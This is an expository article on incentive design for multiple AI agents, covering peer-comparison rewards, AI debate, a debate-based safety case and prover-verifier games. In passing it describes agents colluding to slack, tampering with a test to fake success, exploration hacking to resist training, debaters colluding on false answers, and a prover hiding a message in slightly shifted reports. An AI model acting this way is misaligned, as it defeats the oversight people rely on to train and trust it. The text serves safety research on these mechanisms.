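Suppose each agent receives a batch of bugs that is equally likely to be easy or hard, and only that agent knows which. The two batches are the same kind 80% of the time. An agent can fix all of an easy batch with 2 points of effort, or half of it with 1. It can fix only half of a hard batch, which takes 4 points. Effort stands for whatever makes a model prefer to stop early, such as a habit from previous training.

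If the designer judged each agent separately, she would have to award 4 points for half a batch to make hard batches worth attempting. An agent with an easy batch would then gain 3 points by fixing half, so the designer would have to award more than 5 for a full batch. She can award fewer points overall by comparing the agents. She then awards 3 points for a full batch. For half a batch, she awards 5 points if the other agent also fixed half and nothing if it fixed everything.

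The table shows an agent's average payoff after subtracting effort.

| Batch and choice | Other agent is honest | Other agent always fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, fixes all | 1 | 1 |
| Easy, fixes half | 0 | 4 |
| Hard, fixes half | 0 | 1 |

Honesty is an equilibrium because an agent that slacks on an easy batch will probably look bad next to its partner. But if both always fix half, neither looks bad next to the other, and both do better than if they were honest. An agent with an easy batch prefers to slack if its partner slacks on more than a quarter of easy batches.

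*Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) explains that Demski and Sappington's optimal contract has this structure. Under it, an agent with easy work is exactly indifferent between honesty and slacking when the other agent is honest, so it will slack if it suspects at all that the other might not be.

Demski and Sappington proposed making honesty the best choice for one agent, whatever the other does. In the bug-fixing example, the designer would have to more than double that agent's reward for a full batch, to over 6 points. The other agent could then rely on an honest partner, so its reward would not need to increase.

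### Extra options that expose slacking

Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping Agents from "Cheating"*, found a solution that costs the designer nothing in equilibrium. She offers one agent a range of extra output levels and infers from that agent's choice how much the other is cheating. The payments make honesty the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Glover gives a variant with simpler payments. In the bug-fixing example, it lets the first agent deliver slightly less than half a batch, say a fraction r of the usual half. The designer offsets the effort this saves on a hard batch, then adds 0.2r points to the agent's usual reward if the partner fixed half, or subtracts 0.8 points if the partner fixed everything.

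An agent that has a hard batch loses 0.16(1 − r) on average by doing this if its partner is honest, and gains 0.2r if its partner always fixes half. At r = 0.9, the loss is 0.016 and the gain is 0.18. The agent therefore has a reason to accuse its partner only if the partner is slacking.

This variant has the same weakness as the integer games, because the accuser always does better with r closer to 1 and so has no best choice. If work is counted in whole bugs, the accuser can choose the largest number below half and collect its bonus while both agents keep slacking, unless the designer also cuts the partner's reward.

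In *A Simpler Mechanism That Stops Agents from Cheating* (1994), Glover replaced accusation with confession. Suppose either agent may also fix three-quarters of an easy batch, which takes effort equivalent to 1.5 points. The designer gives 0.6 points more for this than for half a batch, so the agent receives 5.6 points if its partner fixed only half and 0.6 otherwise. The extra effort is equivalent to only 0.5 points, so an agent with an easy batch always does better by fixing three-quarters than by fixing half.

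Each agent can now infer that a partner that fixes half must have a hard batch. When an agent has an easy batch, its partner has a hard one only 20% of the time, so fixing three-quarters is worth 0.2 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, while fixing everything is worth 1. Both agents therefore fix everything in their easy batches, and neither uses the confession option.

Confession suits trained agents better than an endless range of accusations because it needs only one extra option and two short steps of reasoning. But it doesn't stop agents from making a binding side agreement. For example, two agents with easy batches earn 4 points each if they agree to both fix half, compared with 1 point each if they are honest.

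Comparing agents can cause the same problem when their tasks are alike and only their effort is hidden. *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents* (Mookherjee, 1984) analysed this setting. In Glover's numerical example, an agent loses 1 point by working and earns a bonus only if it succeeds and the other fails. With a bonus of 10, both agents working is an equilibrium worth 0 to each, but both slacking is also an equilibrium, worth 1 to each. The designer has to double the bonus to 20 to make working the best choice regardless of what the other agent does.

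### Unequal rewards for identical workers

A shared reward doesn't set the agents against each other, but it can also leave an equilibrium in which both slack. Suppose two agents build one program, and the designer sees only whether it passes a final test. The program passes with probability 0.9 if both agents work, 0.5 if one works and 0.3 if neither does. Each agent loses 0.1 points if it works and earns b points if the program passes.

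If its partner works, an agent gains 0.4b by working too, so it works when the reward b is more than 0.25. If its partner slacks, it gains only 0.2b, so b has to exceed 0.5. With a reward of 0.26 each, both working and both slacking are equilibria. The equilibrium in which both work requires a lot of trust, because an agent prefers to slack if it thinks its partner is more than about 8% likely to slack.

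Winter (2004), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, showed that ruling out slacking with the smallest total reward can require rewarding identical agents differently. Here the designer gives the first agent slightly more than 0.5 and the second slightly more than 0.25. The first agent works whatever its partner does. The second can count on this, so it works too. The rewards total about 0.75 instead of 0.5. Ruling out slacking with equal rewards would take about 0.5 each, for a total of about 1.

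Unequal rewards help because each agent's work makes the other's more valuable. If the program instead passed 70% of the time with one worker, the first worker would add 0.4 to the chance of passing and the second would add 0.2. An agent would then need a reward of more than 0.5 points to work if its partner works, but only 0.25 if its partner doesn't. Equal rewards just above 0.5 would make joint work the only equilibrium, so no extra reward would be needed to rule out others.

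Unlike the bug-fixing agents, these agents have no reason to agree to slack. With rewards of 0.26, each earns 0.134 when both work and 0.078 when neither does. If they slack, it is because they don't trust each other to work, so a side agreement to work would help the designer.

Winter's scheme openly ranks the agents, which is a drawback. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021) showed that a designer can avoid this ranking with private contracts, which leave each agent optimistic about the others' effort.

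### How many agents to test together

In Winter's setting, the designer sees only the final result. Halac, Kremer and Winter (2024), in *Monitoring Teams*, let her divide the agents into groups and observe each group's result separately. An agent completes its task with probability p₁ if it works and p₀ if it slacks, and a group passes only if all its tasks are complete. The designer can form only a limited number of groups.

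If the principal only needs joint work to be one of the equilibria, her expected cost is the same however she groups the agents. A larger group passes less often, so each agent in it needs a bigger bonus, but the principal also pays that bonus less often, and the two effects cancel out.

To rule out slacking, she ranks the agents within each group. The first must be willing to work even if everyone else slacks, the second even if only the first works, and so on. In a group of n agents, this requirement multiplies the bonus of the agent in position j by (p₁/p₀)ⁿ⁻ʲ. The table applies the formula to four agents with an effort cost of 1, where p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.6.

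| How the designer tests the agents | Expected cost if joint work is one equilibrium | Expected cost if it is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 12 | 24.4 |
| Three together and one alone | 12 | 17.3 |
| Two pairs | 12 | 15 |
| Each alone | 12 | 12 |

A designer who checks only that a good equilibrium exists would therefore see no value in testing modules separately. Halac and colleagues prove that if she needs that equilibrium to be the only one, she should use as many tests as she can run and keep the groups as equal in size as possible.

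They also find that she should pair agents who have high effort costs with agents who have low ones. If two of the four agents have a cost of 1 and the other two have a cost of 2, she pays 21 with mixed pairs and 22.5 when the agents in each pair have the same cost. The agents with lower costs come first in the ranking because it is cheaper to compensate them for the risk that their partners slack.

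### When larger rewards are free

These costs matter to an employer who pays in money. Bergemann and colleagues point out that raising an AI's reward may cost nothing and that rewards have no natural limit. If so, the designer of the two-agent program could give each agent 0.51 points and ignore Winter's ranking. The extra 50% would matter only if she used outside AI services that charged for success.

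As with the peer scores, however, raising every reward for the bug-fixing agents by the same factor leaves joint slacking as an equilibrium. To remove it, the designer has to change how each agent's reward depends on its own work.

She can do so by setting the reward for a full batch 1.1 points above the reward for half a batch. An agent then earns 6.1 for a full batch if its partner fixed half, and 1.1 if its partner fixed everything. Fixing the second half takes 1 point of effort, so honesty is always better by 0.1 points. The average reward for honest work on an easy batch is 0.2 × 6.1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 2.1, which is less than the original 3.

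Demski and Sappington's designer couldn't do this without paying more because the agents are risk-averse, meaning they want compensation for uncertain pay. Glover notes that risk-neutral agents, who care only about their average pay, can have dominant incentives for honesty at no extra cost if nothing limits the payments. Training that raises average reward treats an agent as risk-neutral, so this obstacle may matter less for AI. But the new rewards make side agreements more tempting. When both batches are easy, honest agents now get −0.9 each, while joint slacking still earns them 4 each.

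Large rewards also make it more profitable to fake success. In the two-agent program, suppose an agent could do no work and instead tamper with the final test so that the program always passed. If its partner worked, tampering would gain it 0.126 points when the reward is 0.26, and 1.1 points when the reward is 10. An expected penalty of 0.2 would deter it at the smaller reward but not at the larger one. The designer could raise the penalty too, but a penalty works only if she has some chance of catching the tampering.

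### Coupled rewards for two biased agents

Agents may also choose an action on a continuous scale, rather than just working or slacking. For example, two agents might each reserve computing capacity for half of a job, with one inclined to reserve too much and the other too little. In an example by Bergemann and colleagues, both agents know the right amount, θ, but agent 1 prefers θ + b₁ and agent 2 prefers θ + b₂. An agent with a negative bias b prefers less than θ. Each agent loses the squared distance between its action and the amount it prefers, and the designer loses the squared distance between each agent's action and θ.

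The designer doesn't observe the biases, but everyone knows that they lie on the curve b₂ = f(b₁). The function f is continuous and strictly decreasing, with f(0) = 0, so the agents are biased in opposite directions. Each agent can work out the other's bias from its own.

The designer bases the rewards only on the gap between the two actions, D = a₂ − a₁. If she knew b₂ − b₁, the curve would tell her both biases. Write g(s) for the value of b₁ that corresponds to a difference of s. She picks a small positive number η and gives the agents these rewards:

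r₁(D) = 2η ∫₀^(D/η) g(s) ds + D²/2

r₂(D) = −2η ∫₀^(D/η) (g(s) + s) ds + D²/2

An agent's payoff is this reward minus the squared distance from its favourite amount. Setting the derivative with respect to its own action to zero gives its best reply:

a₁ − θ = b₁ − g(D/η) − D/2

a₂ − θ = b₂ − g(D/η) − D/η + D/2

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives D/η = b₂ − b₁, so the gap is D = η(b₂ − b₁), and g(D/η) equals b₁. Each reward then cancels the agent's own bias, leaving agent 1 with an error of −D/2 and agent 2 with an error of D/2. Both errors approach zero as η shrinks.

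The same equations show why there is only one equilibrium. In the second derivative of an agent's payoff, the loss from missing its favourite amount contributes −2 and the D²/2 term contributes +1. The integral terms can only lower the total, because g(s) falls as s rises while g(s) + s rises. The second derivative is therefore always negative, so each payoff has a single peak and the agent has exactly one best reply, even to a partner that randomises. Any equilibrium must satisfy both equations, and they allow only one value of D and hence one pair of actions.

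Suppose the curve is f(b) = −b/2, the biases are 0.2 and −0.1, and η = 0.1. Then g(s) = −2s/3, and the rewards reduce to disagreement penalties of about 6.17D² for agent 1 and 2.83D² for agent 2. The equilibrium gap is −0.03, so agent 1 chooses 0.015 too much and agent 2 chooses 0.015 too little. The designer loses 0.00045, compared with 0.05 if each agent chose its favourite amount.

Agent 1 has the larger bias, so it needs the larger penalty to pull it all the way to θ. With equal penalties of 4.5D², the gap would be the same size, but the agents would miss θ by 0.065 and 0.035, on either side of their average bias of 0.05.

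The theorem does not establish whether trained agents would reach the equilibrium, and it is not accompanied by an experiment. In this example, if the agents take turns choosing their best replies, each full round closes about 36% of the remaining distance to equilibrium. With η = 0.01, the final errors are ten times smaller, but each round closes only about 4%. A designer who wants more accuracy may therefore have to train for longer.

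### A joint choice by the two agents

Bergemann and colleagues prove uniqueness for agents that choose separately. The following calculation is not in their paper. It uses the same numbers, but the agents choose together to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

The two penalties add up to 9D², so the agents maximise

−(x − 0.2)² − (y + 0.1)² − 9(y − x)²,

where x and y are their errors. The best choice is x ≈ 0.058 and y ≈ 0.042. Both agents now reserve too much, and their errors lie on either side of the average bias, 0.05. The designer loses about 0.005, eleven times as much as in equilibrium, though still only a tenth of what she would lose without the coupled rewards.

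Uniqueness doesn't rule out this joint choice, because the choice isn't an equilibrium. Reducing η doesn't help either, because it gives the agents a stronger incentive to match, so both errors approach 0.05 instead of zero. If the curve were f(b) = −b, the average bias would be zero, and the joint choice would be close to θ.

The agents would have trouble agreeing on this choice, however, because agent 1 gains about 0.018 compared with the equilibrium and agent 2 loses about 0.011. Agent 2 would need compensation, a favour in return on a later job, or a goal that gives weight to agent 1's payoff.

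Without any of these, the agents can agree only on choices that both prefer to the equilibrium. In this example, every such choice leaves both errors at 0.015 or less. Agent 1 gains only if agent 2 raises its amount, and agent 2 gains only if agent 1 lowers its own, so any deal moves both amounts closer to θ. Agents that can compensate each other or that share a goal are therefore a greater risk to the designer than agents that can only talk.

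### Biases off the known curve

The rewards measure only the difference between the biases and rely on the curve for everything else. If the real biases are off the curve, there is still one equilibrium when each agent knows the other's bias, but its outcome can be wrong. With f(b) = −b/2, the best-reply equations give both agents an extra error of (b₁ + 2b₂)/3, which is zero only on the curve. This error doesn't depend on η, so the designer can't reduce it by tightening the rewards.

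A small departure does limited harm. If agent 2's bias is −0.08 instead of −0.1, each agent's choice rises by about 0.013.

If both agents have a bias of 0.2, they choose the same amount, and the designer sees no disagreement to correct. Each is off by 0.2, as it would be without the coupled rewards. Two copies of one model could easily share a bias, so the method needs agents whose biases differ in a way the designer already understands.

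When the biases lie off the curve, an agent may also be unable to infer its partner's bias and have to act on a guess. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that biases might fall anywhere in the plane, and that the designer could then no longer secure her ideal outcome. How to couple the rewards in that case is an open problem.

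## Two debaters before a judge

The agents with coupled rewards could both gain from a joint plan if one compensated the other. AI debate tries to remove any such gain by making each debater's reward the other's loss. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems give answers and argue over them, a person decides which side argued better, and that side gets the reward.

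Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from code review. One debater writes a large change to a codebase, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first debater traces through the function to defend it, and the second replies that the trace misdescribes a library. Eventually the dispute narrows to which version of the library is in use, which the judge can check without reading the rest of the code.

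### Why every equilibrium has the same value

Let u(s, t) be the first debater's average payoff when it plays strategy s and the second plays t. The second debater gets −u(s, t), so it wants u to be as low as possible. Suppose the game has two Nash equilibria, (s, t) and (s′, t′). Then

u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) ≥ u(s′, t′).

The left inequality holds because the first debater can't gain by switching from s to s′ when its opponent plays t. The right one holds because the second debater can't gain, and so can't lower u, by switching from t′ to t when its opponent plays s′. Swapping the two equilibria gives u(s′, t′) ≥ u(s, t′) ≥ u(s, t). All four payoffs therefore equal the same number v, called the value of the game.

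Combining strategies from different equilibria also gives an equilibrium, such as (s′, t). The first debater can get at most v against t, and s′ achieves this. The second debater can't reduce u below v against s′, and t keeps it at v. Neither debater can therefore gain by changing strategy.

An equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees at least v against any opponent, so a debater, unlike the two graders, doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the other will play.

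### Equal payoffs, different answers

The theorem is about the debaters' payoffs, but the designer cares about which answers they give. Suppose each debater can give the true answer, a plausible falsehood or an obvious falsehood. The judge always spots the obvious falsehood but can't tell the plausible one from the truth, so picks between those two by coin toss. The table shows the first debater's average payoff.

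| First debater's answer | Other says the truth | Other says a plausible falsehood | Other says an obvious falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plausible falsehood | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obvious falsehood | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The game has a value of 0 and four equilibria in which neither debater randomises. In one of them, both debaters give the plausible falsehood, so the designer is certain to get a wrong answer.

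Honesty is a winning move in this game because an honest debater secures the value of the game. It is not the only winning move, because at least one dishonest strategy also secures that value. The claim that honesty is a winning move corresponds to partial implementation, and the stronger claim that it is the only one corresponds to full implementation.

Suppose the judge were slightly better, so that an honest debater earned 0.02 on average against the plausible falsehood. Then the stronger claim would hold, and every equilibrium would be honest. If the falsehood were still part of some equilibrium, it would also form an equilibrium with honesty, where it would have to earn 0, but it earns −0.02. If the judge instead favored the falsehood by the same amount, the only equilibrium would be for both debaters to give the falsehood.

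Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, adopt the stronger standard and call a debate truth-promoting only if every equilibrium gives a true answer. In their simplest model, each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1. The debaters then take turns revealing true facts to a judge who updates correctly but will hear only a limited number of facts. A coin toss decides who speaks first. Each debater's score is the distance from its opponent's answer to the judge's final belief, minus the distance from its own answer to that belief. The best answers are all those in an interval whose ends are the beliefs the judge would reach under the two orders of speaking.

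For example, suppose a patch is safe and there are four accurate test reports, but the judge will read only one from each debater. Reports 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4, leave the judge 30% confident that the patch is safe. Reports 1 and 3, or 2 and 4, leave the judge 70% confident, and the other pairs fall in between. Whichever report comes first, the second speaker can choose one that leaves the judge at 30% or 70%, whichever it prefers. All answers from 30% to 70% are then equally good choices for the debaters, and the correct answer, 100%, loses to 70%.

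Neither debater in this example says anything false. Kovařík and Carey prove that the problem disappears if each debater can reveal as many facts as the answer depends on, because either one can then present all the relevant facts without the other. Revealing that many facts about a large codebase would defeat the purpose of the debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

To keep debates short, earlier protocols let one debater split its claim into subclaims and had the opponent pick one to attack. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that a factor exists, but finding it may be infeasible. Obfuscated arguments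 also arose in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

Prover-estimator debate gives the opponent an easier job. One AI, the prover, answers the question and breaks it down. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
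2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true. A second draw makes each subclaim true or false, and the protocol works out what answer they imply.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to dig into, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for it.
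5. At the bottom, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

At each level, the prover receives

stake × bet × (implied answer − estimator's earlier probability),

where the bet is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the implied answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The estimator receives the negative of this amount. With d levels of subclaims, the stakes start at 1/ρ^(d+1) for the opening answer and grow by a factor of ρ at each step, reaching 1 for the human check. The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors.

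Suppose the prover correctly says that a patch is safe and offers three tests, at least two of which must pass, and all three pass. There is one level of subclaims and ρ = 2, so the stakes are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An honest estimator says 100% throughout, and the prover earns 0.25.

If the estimator gives 40% instead, the prover's opening reward falls to 0.10 on average, and the prover bets "too low". If the estimator then reports that the tests pass, the prover gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.30, for a total of 0.40. The estimator can instead give each test a 60% chance of passing, in a joint distribution under which at least two pass 40% of the time. The prover then picks a test, bets "too low" again and gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 when a person confirms that the test passes. This brings the prover's total to 0.50, so the estimator loses more than if it had reported that the tests pass.

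Obfuscation no longer helps a dishonest prover. Suppose it claims that a flawed codebase is safe, divides the code into four parts, divides one of those into four, and continues for ten levels. The bottom level has about a million pieces, one of them flawed, and neither debater knows which. An opponent that had to choose where to look would find the flaw about once in a million debates. The estimator can instead say that the codebase is unsafe and give each of the first four parts a 25% chance of containing the flaw, each of the next four about 6%, and so on. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by betting against them on the way down. At the bottom, a bet that the piece is sound nearly always wins about a millionth of a point, but once in a million times it loses almost a whole point, so the average gain is zero.

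### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. If a conclusion requires all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ is q. If it requires most of the studies on a drug to be favourable, and two-thirds are, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

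By the completeness theorem, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, on nearly all questions, provided that it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable. Stability explains why the stakes grow. An estimator hiding an error of size e must spread it over the subclaims, which leaves its estimate of at least one off by e/ρ or more. The next stake is ρ times larger, so the estimator loses at least as much by waiting as by admitting the error at once.

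Soundness, which protects against a dishonest prover, does not require stability. Whatever the prover's strategy, some estimator with moderately more computing power can limit the prover's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may fail to win, but a dishonest one gains no advantage. A designer can make an argument stable by asking for many independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

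Together, the two theorems meet the every-equilibrium standard for Stackelberg equilibria in which the prover leads. The prover can commit first because an honest prover does well against any estimator, however powerful. The estimator has to follow because the proof builds it by running the prover repeatedly against itself.

Every equilibrium is mostly correct, as a comparison of the prover's payoffs shows. Payoffs here are in units of 1/ρ^(d+1), and ε is a small tolerance. An honest prover is guaranteed at least 1 − 2ε. A prover that is wrong on a share γ of questions earns at most 1 − γ + ε against the best estimator, and at most 1 − γ + 2ε against one within ε of its best reply. In equilibrium, the prover could gain at most ε by switching to honesty. So 1 − 2ε is at most 1 − γ + 3ε, and γ is therefore at most 5ε. This bound is an average over questions, so the judge may still be wrong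 about any particular one.

The July 2026 version corrects a theorem from an earlier version. UK AISI's list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, still uses the earlier stability condition, which it describes as autoregressive, meaning that the condition takes the subclaims one after another. In the corrected version, the estimator gives a single joint distribution over all the subclaims, and the stability condition covers every such distribution.

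The computation the estimator needs therefore grows with a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per level, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten. Deep debates also produce a weak training signal. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the reward for a correct answer is 1/4,096 of the stake at the human check.

A good estimator may also be hard to find. The proof builds one by a gradient-descent procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and computing those would take exponential time. UK AISI suspects this is unavoidable. The finished estimator is compact enough for a trained model to represent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

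Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the estimator stays close to its best reply. They also suggest using the prover's average payoff to judge whether training has worked, since a prover that is often wrong should score below a known threshold. But if the estimator is weak or performs below its ability, a dishonest prover can score well too.

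### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what else a developer would have to show before relying on such a theorem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline datacentre, which the company resets after each job. They had prover-estimator debate in mind but wrote before the correction. The argument makes four claims:

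1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The equilibrium theorem supports the second claim but doesn't fully establish it. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a procedure that would lay out every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges settle each branch, which would take too much computation to run. For the claim to hold, debate has to reproduce the results of this procedure, and the procedure has to find the truth. The procedure might fail to do so if people make systematic mistakes, or if a debater uses one term in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination would catch a debater who shifts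 the meaning of a term, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

The first claim is harder to support. A developer can see that further training brings little improvement, but this is evidence only of a local equilibrium, in which no small change to either debater's weights raises its payoff. A debater might do much better with a counterargument it has never tried. In the example from the earlier table, both debaters could finish training still giving the plausible falsehood because neither had ever asked a question that would expose it every time.

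A model might also avoid such a strategy on purpose, so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues consider it the main way training could fail to reach a global equilibrium. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that resisted reinforcement learning in this way on selected tasks.

One proposed test is to hold the prover fixed and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward falls substantially, the debaters had not reached equilibrium. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that they had, but an estimator that avoids certain strategies would give the same result. Another proposal is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward further exploration could have earned. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees, and call this a major gap.

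The fourth claim is that the damage from the remaining mistakes is limited. At an error rate of 1%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions in one job makes ten mistakes on average. The safety case assumes that each mistake is as harmful as possible, so the developer must show that sabotage would take clearly more than ten mistakes. Resetting the datacentre should stop the agent from spreading a plan over several jobs, but copies of one model might still coordinate without communicating.

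The experiments so far leave most of these questions open. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not when the information gap was smaller. Most of the experiments used the same dataset and short debates. Buhl and colleagues call the overall argument weak with current techniques, which seems right, since its first claim depends on a method that doesn't exist yet.

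### What two debaters could gain by colluding

The two debaters' rewards always add up to zero, so the debaters can't both gain, even with a binding agreement. Debate is therefore better protected against collusion than the setups with peer-scored graders or bug-fixing agents, who could all raise their rewards together.

The protection covers only rewards, and debaters may care about other things, such as whether a particular false answer is accepted. The following calculation isn't in the paper but uses the payoffs of prover-estimator debate. Suppose the prover gives a false answer, the estimator declares it certain, and the prover bets "about right" at every level. Each then gets exactly the payoff it would get if both were honest, which is a gain of 1/ρ^(d+1) for the prover and a loss for the estimator. If both prefer the false answer even slightly, both are therefore better off colluding.

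Such a deal isn't automatically stable, because the estimator could gain 1/ρ^(d+1) by telling the truth. With ρ = 2, five levels and a stake of 1 at the human check, that gain is 1/64, or about 0.016. If the designer accepts only answers that the estimator endorses, and the estimator values the false answer at more than 0.016, the estimator has no reason to break the deal. The prover could also cheat by betting against the estimate it wanted, but a prover that leads has already committed to its strategy.

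The designer can multiply all the rewards by 64, which would raise the amount needed to secure the estimator's cooperation to 1. This helps if the debaters' outside interests are fixed and modest, but she cannot measure them directly.

The prover and estimator are more likely to share an outside interest when one model plays both parts, as it does during training in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Training still discourages collusion, because it rewards the estimator whenever it exposes a false answer. Collusion can last only if the estimator almost never tries to expose one, which is a form of exploration hacking. An estimator built from a different model would be less likely to share the prover's goals, although models trained on similar data might still have some in common.

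Asking people to judge every debate would be slow, so the safety case relies on a model that simulates human judges. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that this model could also collude with the debaters by misrepresenting human judgement. Giving the debaters opposed rewards does not prevent this.

### Aims that don't affect who wins

A debater can also pursue an outside aim without an accomplice. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater that wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can argue honestly that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that points to maintenance failures. The verdict is correct, and the opponent has no reason to object because its reward depends only on who wins.

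They analyse this in an older protocol, in which a prover steps through a long computation, reporting the probability of each next step. A cross-examiner can stop the debate at any step and have the verifier check that report. To convey a hidden yes-or-no fact, the prover shifts all its reports slightly, up for yes or down for no. If the shift is below 1/(16D), where D is at least 150 and grows with the computation's sensitivity to errors, the prover wins almost as often as with honest reports. The information it conveys grows at least in proportion to the square of the shift times the number of steps, until the fact is fully disclosed. At D = 150 the shift must be below 1/2,400, and that product reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so the leak matters mainly in very long debates.

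Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner also challenge a steady drift over the last W steps. This catches shifts of at least 1/(D√W), so a window of 256 steps would be enough to catch a shift of 1/(16D). In their theorem, an honest prover with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and one that shifts its reports by a detectable amount wins at most 0.7% of the time. The verifier has to do more work, and the result covers only a constant shift by one debater. A cross-examiner that also wanted the message to get through would have to give up a win.

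### When the rewards aren't opposed

Debaters who care only about the game can still share an interest in avoiding effort. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and looking for flaws reduces a debater's payoff by 0.1. A debater that looks while its opponent doesn't wins 80% of the time, and otherwise each wins half the time. Each does better by looking, whatever the other does, so both look and average −0.1. They would both prefer an agreement not to look, which would raise their average to 0 but give the judge poorer arguments. The agreement would need enforcement here, but when rewards are further from zero-sum, refusing to argue can be an equilibrium.

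*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case, with rational debaters in general rather than AI systems. Each debater wants true beliefs but dislikes changing its mind. Its payoff is w times the number of its beliefs that end up true, minus the number of times it changes a belief. It can refuse to debate or argue in any of 16 ways, which differ in whose beliefs supply the premises and the conclusion.

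Handfield and colleagues list equilibria for a debate over three propositions, with an 80% chance of continuing after each step, at four values of w between 2.5 and 9.5. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium at all four values because either debater can end the debate by refusing. Each debater is then right about half of the propositions on average. At w = 9.5, there is also an equilibrium in which both argue from their own beliefs to conclusions they reject. This forces them to correct themselves and works much better. The two equilibria have different values, which could not happen in a zero-sum debate. However, a debater that expects the other to refuse gains nothing by being willing to argue.

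Caring more about the truth can make the pair of debaters less accurate. For some values of w, the debaters choose at random between ways of arguing in every equilibrium, and each must randomise so that the other is indifferent between its replies. As both care more about the truth, each must use less helpful arguments to keep the other indifferent. When debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, refusal becomes the equilibrium over a much wider range, because arguing is then a less reliable way to reach the truth.

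## A prover and a verifier that learn together

In debate, the judge stays the same while the debaters train, but a designer can train the judge too. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) sends a message about a yes-or-no question, and a weaker model (the verifier) gives the verdict. The verifier's reward depends on being right, while the prover's depends only on getting a "yes". The designer hopes the verifier will learn to accept only claims it can check.

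Suppose the verifier must decide whether a program ever crashes, and half of the programs do. The prover can find an input that crashes the program if there is one. The verifier can't search for such an input, but it can run the program on whatever the prover sends. A crashing input is therefore a valid certificate, which exists only when the answer is "yes". The prover earns 1 if the verifier says "yes", and the verifier earns 1 if its verdict is correct. The table shows their average payoffs, with the prover's first.

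| Prover | Verifier runs the input | Verifier always says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a crashing input if there is one | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| Always sends junk | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |

If the prover and verifier choose at the same time, there is a good equilibrium in which the prover sends crashing inputs and the verifier runs them. There is also a useless equilibrium in which the prover sends junk and the verifier ignores it and is right only half the time. The verifier gains nothing by running junk, and the prover gains nothing by sending crashing inputs that the verifier won't run. If running an input reduces the verifier's payoff even slightly, the verifier strictly prefers to keep ignoring the prover.

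Now suppose the verifier commits to a strategy first. If it commits to running the input, the prover's best reply is to send an input that causes a crash whenever it can, and every verdict is correct. Always saying "no" would earn the verifier only 0.5, so it commits to running the input. Moving first therefore removes the useless equilibrium without changing the rewards.

### Eight orders of play

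*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares eight versions of the game. They differ in who chooses a strategy first and in when the players learn which case they face. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it that the answer is "yes" when that is true, and sound if no prover can convince it of this when it is false.

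| Order | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, case | Always complete and sound |
| Verifier, case, prover | Always complete and sound |
| Both at once, then case | Can be complete and sound, but the verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, case | The prover sends nothing informative |
| The four orders in which the verifier sees the case before choosing | The verifier picks the right answer for that case and never learns to check |

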